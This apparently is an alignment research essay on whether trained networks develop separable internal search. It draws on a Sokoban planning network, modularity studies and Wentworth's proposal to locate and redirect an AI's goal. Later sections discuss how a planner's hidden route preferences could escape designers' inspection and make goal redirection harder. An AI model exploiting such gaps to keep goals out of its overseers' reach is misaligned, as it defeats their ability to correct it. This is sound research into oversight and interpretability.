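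In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Vendrov called general methods for producing heuristics a strong argument for expecting internal search, but had two reservations. The first was that recursion favours search only in recurrent networks, which excludes ordinary transformers. This matters less for language models that write out their reasoning, because they can continue a computation for many more steps by reading their own earlier output. The second was that gradient descent favours small weights, which is not the same as favouring short programs. Vendrov pointed out that engineers could shrink large language models only about twofold before performance fell sharply, which suggests that most of the weights were in use. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a solution with even half its directions free would still take up a very large region.

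This debate is about whether training favours search, while the irreducibility argument is about whether training can reach it. If Vendrov is right, networks may lack search simply because heuristics do better, even if small improvements could have built a search procedure. If Wentworth is right, a finished search would do better than heuristics, but there might still be no way to reach it through small steps that each lower the error, even if the region of good settings is large. The absence of search in a trained network is therefore poor evidence for the irreducibility argument unless we also know that search would have lowered the error.

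### Sokoban on larger boards

The Sokoban network offers a limited test of how well an entangled planner generalizes. It trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and Taufeeque and colleagues then tested it on larger ones. Its final part accepts only the original board size, so they replaced that part with a small probe that reads the next move from the last layer.

On a winding level made of long alleys, the network succeeded on boards up to 15 by 15 and failed on larger ones. It solved the level with the fork and the two dead ends at 20 by 20, but not at 30 by 30 or 40 by 40. It failed on the larger boards because a route's activation in the path channels weakens as the route gets longer. On the largest board, the plan could not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares.

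The researchers then multiplied the recurrent weights, which update and maintain the plan, by a constant factor:

| Level | Original weights | Multiplied by 1.2 | Multiplied by 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winding alleys | Solved up to 15 × 15 | Solved up to 25 × 25 | Not reported |
| Fork with dead ends | Solved at 20 × 20, not at 30 × 30 | Solved up to 40 × 40 | Stuck in a loop at 40 × 40 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. According to the main text, however, the network solved a 40-by-40 level with a factor of 1.4. The appendix describes the tests in more detail and reports that the network failed at 1.4, so 1.2 is probably correct.

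The range between too weak and too strong is narrow, probably because changes in activation compound with each square. Suppose each extra square multiplies a route's activation by 0.8, and the network cannot use an activation below 0.05. The route fades after about 13 squares. Multiplying 0.8 by 1.2 gives 0.96, which extends the route to about 73 squares. Multiplying it by 1.4 gives 1.12, so the activation grows with every square and a failed route no longer fades. These numbers are only illustrative, because the real network limits its activations. But at 1.4 it did fail to erase a wrong path from its plan, while activations elsewhere changed chaotically.

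This result partly supports the defender. A hand-written search could handle a larger board by running for longer, whereas in this network the same weights extend good routes and erase bad ones, so strengthening them to improve one job can disrupt the other. But the original network already had all the mechanisms it needed for the 40-by-40 level, and a modest change in their strength was enough to make them work there. Training on slightly larger boards would probably have pushed the weights in the same direction.

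The test also varied the size of the problem but not the kind of goal. Wentworth's example of a search that accepts new goals is a path-finder that works for any start and end point. The Sokoban network meets a similar standard, since it plans for targets anywhere on the board, but it would not meet a stricter one, such as preferring long routes on request.

### Extending a route and stopping it at a wall

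A defender of the irreducibility argument could also accept that prediction and evaluation are entangled, but divide the planner into different parts. The argument might apply to two parts of the Sokoban network, the one that extends routes and the signal that stops them at walls. Each seems useless without the other, since the signal only acts on routes being extended, and without it they would run through walls.

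Let e be the strength of extension and s the strength of stopping, each between 0 and 1. Suppose that in a share p of levels the route never comes near a wall, so that extension helps by itself, and that in the rest it helps only in combination with stopping:

gain = e · [p + (1 − p) · s]

When p = 0.2 and both strengths are zero, the slope is 0.2 for e and zero for s, so extension starts to grow alone. Stopping depends on extension in this case. The slope for s has risen to 0.4 by the time e reaches 0.5, so stopping grows too.

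The defender does better if extension without stopping is harmful, for example because the agent wastes moves pushing boxes at walls. If h is the size of this harm, then

gain = e · [p + (1 − p) · (s − h(1 − s))]

With p = 0.2, h = 0.5 and s = 0, the slope for e is −0.2. Training would then suppress extension, and without extension the slope for stopping would be zero. Training can therefore get stuck even when neither mechanism is all-or-nothing. But even a weak stopping signal is enough to get it unstuck, because the slope for e becomes positive once s exceeds about 0.17.

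Nobody has measured these quantities in the Sokoban network, but the harmless case seems more likely. A route that extends by only one square will often not hit a wall, and longer extensions can develop later. Negative activation also helps the network avoid traps, so some of it may have been present before routes grew long.

Dividing a mechanism more finely also tends to weaken the argument. In the product model, the wait was far shorter with two weak factors than with three, so two parts of the planner that depend on each other are a much smaller obstacle than three would be. Several such pairs would seriously delay learning only if the network could not benefit from completing one pair before starting the next.

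### What counts as search

Gradualists can make their case too easy to argue by using "search" loosely. If any procedure that turns a situation into a good plan counts as search, then the Sokoban network searches, but so do many networks that nobody would call general planners.

Wentworth and Vendrov disagree partly because they use the word "search" differently. Vendrov says human problem-solvers evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities directly and rely on abstractions and analogies for the rest. He therefore calls human reasoning "not very search-like". Wentworth describes human planning in much the same way but treats it as the main example of general-purpose search. When a reader objected that Wentworth's definition would include lookup tables, Wentworth answered that the definition excludes methods that work only for a small number of problems.

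That reply still leaves difficult cases. Gauss–Jordan elimination, a standard method for solving systems of linear equations, works on a vast number of problems but never evaluates a wrong answer. Vendrov thinks it would be strange to call this search. Oliver Sourbut, another commenter, would count a procedure as search only if it evaluates proposals in some way, even if the first one is good enough. *Searching for Search* concludes that researchers do not really know what search is, and that there are many more possible search algorithms than the usual examples suggest.

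The defender's reply can be stated without the word, as a claim about what happens when the goal changes. To test it, researchers could give a network goals of a kind that never appeared in training, leave its weights unchanged and see whether it plans for them competently. They could then look for a part that determines the goal and check whether editing it leaves the predictions intact. A network that passed the first test but failed the second would be a general planner without a separate evaluator, and the defender's reply would be wrong whatever we called the network's algorithm.

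### How entangled parts might separate

Even if general planning needs separate parts, they may not have to start out separate. A network could first plan with shared weights and later divide the work among different weights. Every stage would then contain some prediction and some evaluation, so the irreducibility argument would not apply.

Biologists have studied when such a division arises. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon published simulations in which networks evolved under changing goals that were always built from the same subproblems. According to *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013), these networks became modular and adapted quickly, while networks that evolved under unchanging goals were non-modular and adapted slowly. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) reproduced the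 effect in a model simple enough to solve mathematically.

A general planner faces a similar situation if its goals change while the way the world works stays the same. The delivery cart might have to reach a bay one day and save its battery the next, but the aisles lead to the same places. Both goals share the subproblem of predicting where the aisles lead. The Sokoban network was always rewarded for putting boxes on targets, so its lack of a separate evaluator is weak evidence about networks trained on many goals.

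The comparison is imperfect because the networks in the simulations had to change to meet a new goal, which favoured structures that were easy to modify. An agent that receives its goal as an input can switch goals without changing any weights, so it may be under less pressure to keep its parts separate.

Clune and colleagues found that modules can arise even when the goal stays the same. They evolved networks to detect whether particular patterns were present on both the left and right sides of an eight-pixel input. Selection favoured only performance in some populations, and also favoured fewer or shorter connections in others. After 25,000 generations, they measured modularity with a score, Q, that is higher when connections fall mostly within groups of nodes.

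| Result | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity, Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% of runs | 56% of runs |
| Median performance | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |

For the last row, they used only networks that had already mastered the first task. They also found networks that performed perfectly at many levels of modularity, which helps explain why selection for performance alone did not produce modules. Something else had to put entangled solutions at a disadvantage. In gradient descent, a penalty on connections can do this. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) describes reinforcement-learning agents that developed separate modules for horizontal and vertical movement as the penalty increased. When the penalty became too large, the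 agents' returns collapsed.

These modules divide a task into subtasks, such as left and right or horizontal and vertical. A world model and an evaluator are harder to separate, because the evaluator has to evaluate the world model's predictions. The experiments show that training pressures can produce separate parts, but not that they would divide a planner into a world model and an evaluator.

### Modules in today's trained networks

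*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports a good deal of modularity in six large language models, tested on 46 tasks involving language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. For each task, the researchers identified the most important 0.1 per cent of neurons and replaced their activations with those from a version of the problem with a different answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 per cent on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5 per cent on tasks in other domains.

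GPT-2, a much weaker model that could not do the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. This fits the idea that modules develop along with ability, although comparing different models cannot show modules forming within a single model. *Pre-carved Niches* (2026) notes that earlier studies of this modularity examined only fully trained networks, and instead follows groups of neurons from the earliest steps of training.

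Smaller networks give similar results. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) reports that networks trained on several rules contained sets of weights that preserved performance on one rule but did worse on the others. The separation was less clear when the rules shared more of their computation. Prediction and evaluation may also share much of their computation, so they may be less clearly separated in networks that plan.

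The answer also depends on how researchers look for modules. *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha, 2024) found that ordinary trained networks were very hard to split into independent clusters, and added a term to the training loss that made them easier to split. But *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) shows that a network can seem entangled because its modules do not line up with individual neurons. Each neuron may contribute to two functions while different combinations of neurons carry each function separately.

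They tested this on a recurrent network trained on 11 simple cognitive tasks. One task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another was to report which of two stimuli was stronger. They scored how well they could disable one task without harming the other. In one type of network, the score was 0.00 when they disabled individual neurons, 0.37 when they first rotated the activations to find better combinations, and 0.47 when they allowed a more flexible transformation.

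This result raises a reasonable doubt about the Sokoban network. Taufeeque and colleagues examined its individual channels and the kernels between them, so a combination of channels might separate prediction from evaluation more cleanly than any single channel does. But the doubt is limited, because Saha and colleagues chose two tasks with no computation in common, whereas the Sokoban network's preference for short routes comes from how fast its predictions spread. Reading the activations differently would not remove that dependence.

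None of these studies found a world model and an evaluator separating inside a network that had learned to plan.

### Finding and redirecting a goal

Whether the parts separate also affects what people could do about a planner with the wrong goal. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth proposes looking inside an AI for its search process and its internal concept of what its designers want, then connecting the two so that the search pursues that concept. If this worked, it would solve the inner alignment problem of getting a trained system to pursue the objective its designers chose, but the designers would still have to choose a good objective.

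The proposal assumes the system has a search process that accepts new goals. It would suit a system with what Carlsmith calls clean goal-directedness, where a goal occupies its own slot. The Sokoban network has no single slot for its goal. Someone who moved the targets would redirect the plan but leave the preferences for short and straight routes unchanged, and might not know those preferences existed.

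These preferences do no harm in Sokoban, where short routes earn more reward anyway. In a more capable system, a preference without a clear location could matter more, because someone inspecting the explicit goal would miss it.

Separate heuristics can also cause problems when the goal changes. One commenter noted that the chess engine Stockfish could in principle search for a different goal, such as having as many pawns as possible. Its knowledge of which positions lead to a win would then be of little use, and its tables of solved endgames would have to be recomputed. Wentworth answers that many heuristics depend on the environment and would remain useful if the goal changed. This seems right for straight-line distance in a maze, but much less so for a chess evaluator. The redirected system might pursue its new goal, but far less competently than the old one.

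Another difficulty is deciding which search to redirect. A general planner would set itself many subgoals, and fixing all of them on one target would make it useless. Wentworth would redirect only the outermost search, which sets the overall goal, and let it keep choosing subgoals. He also expects that designers would have to repeat the procedure during training, while the search is only partly formed. If planning grows out of entangled heuristics, the system may pursue something for a long time before it has an outermost search to redirect.

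Wentworth suggests that a system without a search of this kind might not be very dangerous, because dangerous intelligence may require one. This is reassuring only if entangled planners stay narrow, which nobody has established. If they can become general without separating their parts, a system could be highly capable and still have no single goal for its designers to replace.

Designers could instead try to reserve part of the network for the goal during training. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) describes a method that confines chosen capabilities to particular regions of a network by controlling which weights each piece of data can change. Applying this method to a planner would require training data that teaches preferences without also teaching predictions. The method might also reduce performance, since the agents that learned prediction and evaluation in separate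 stages did worse than those that learned them together.
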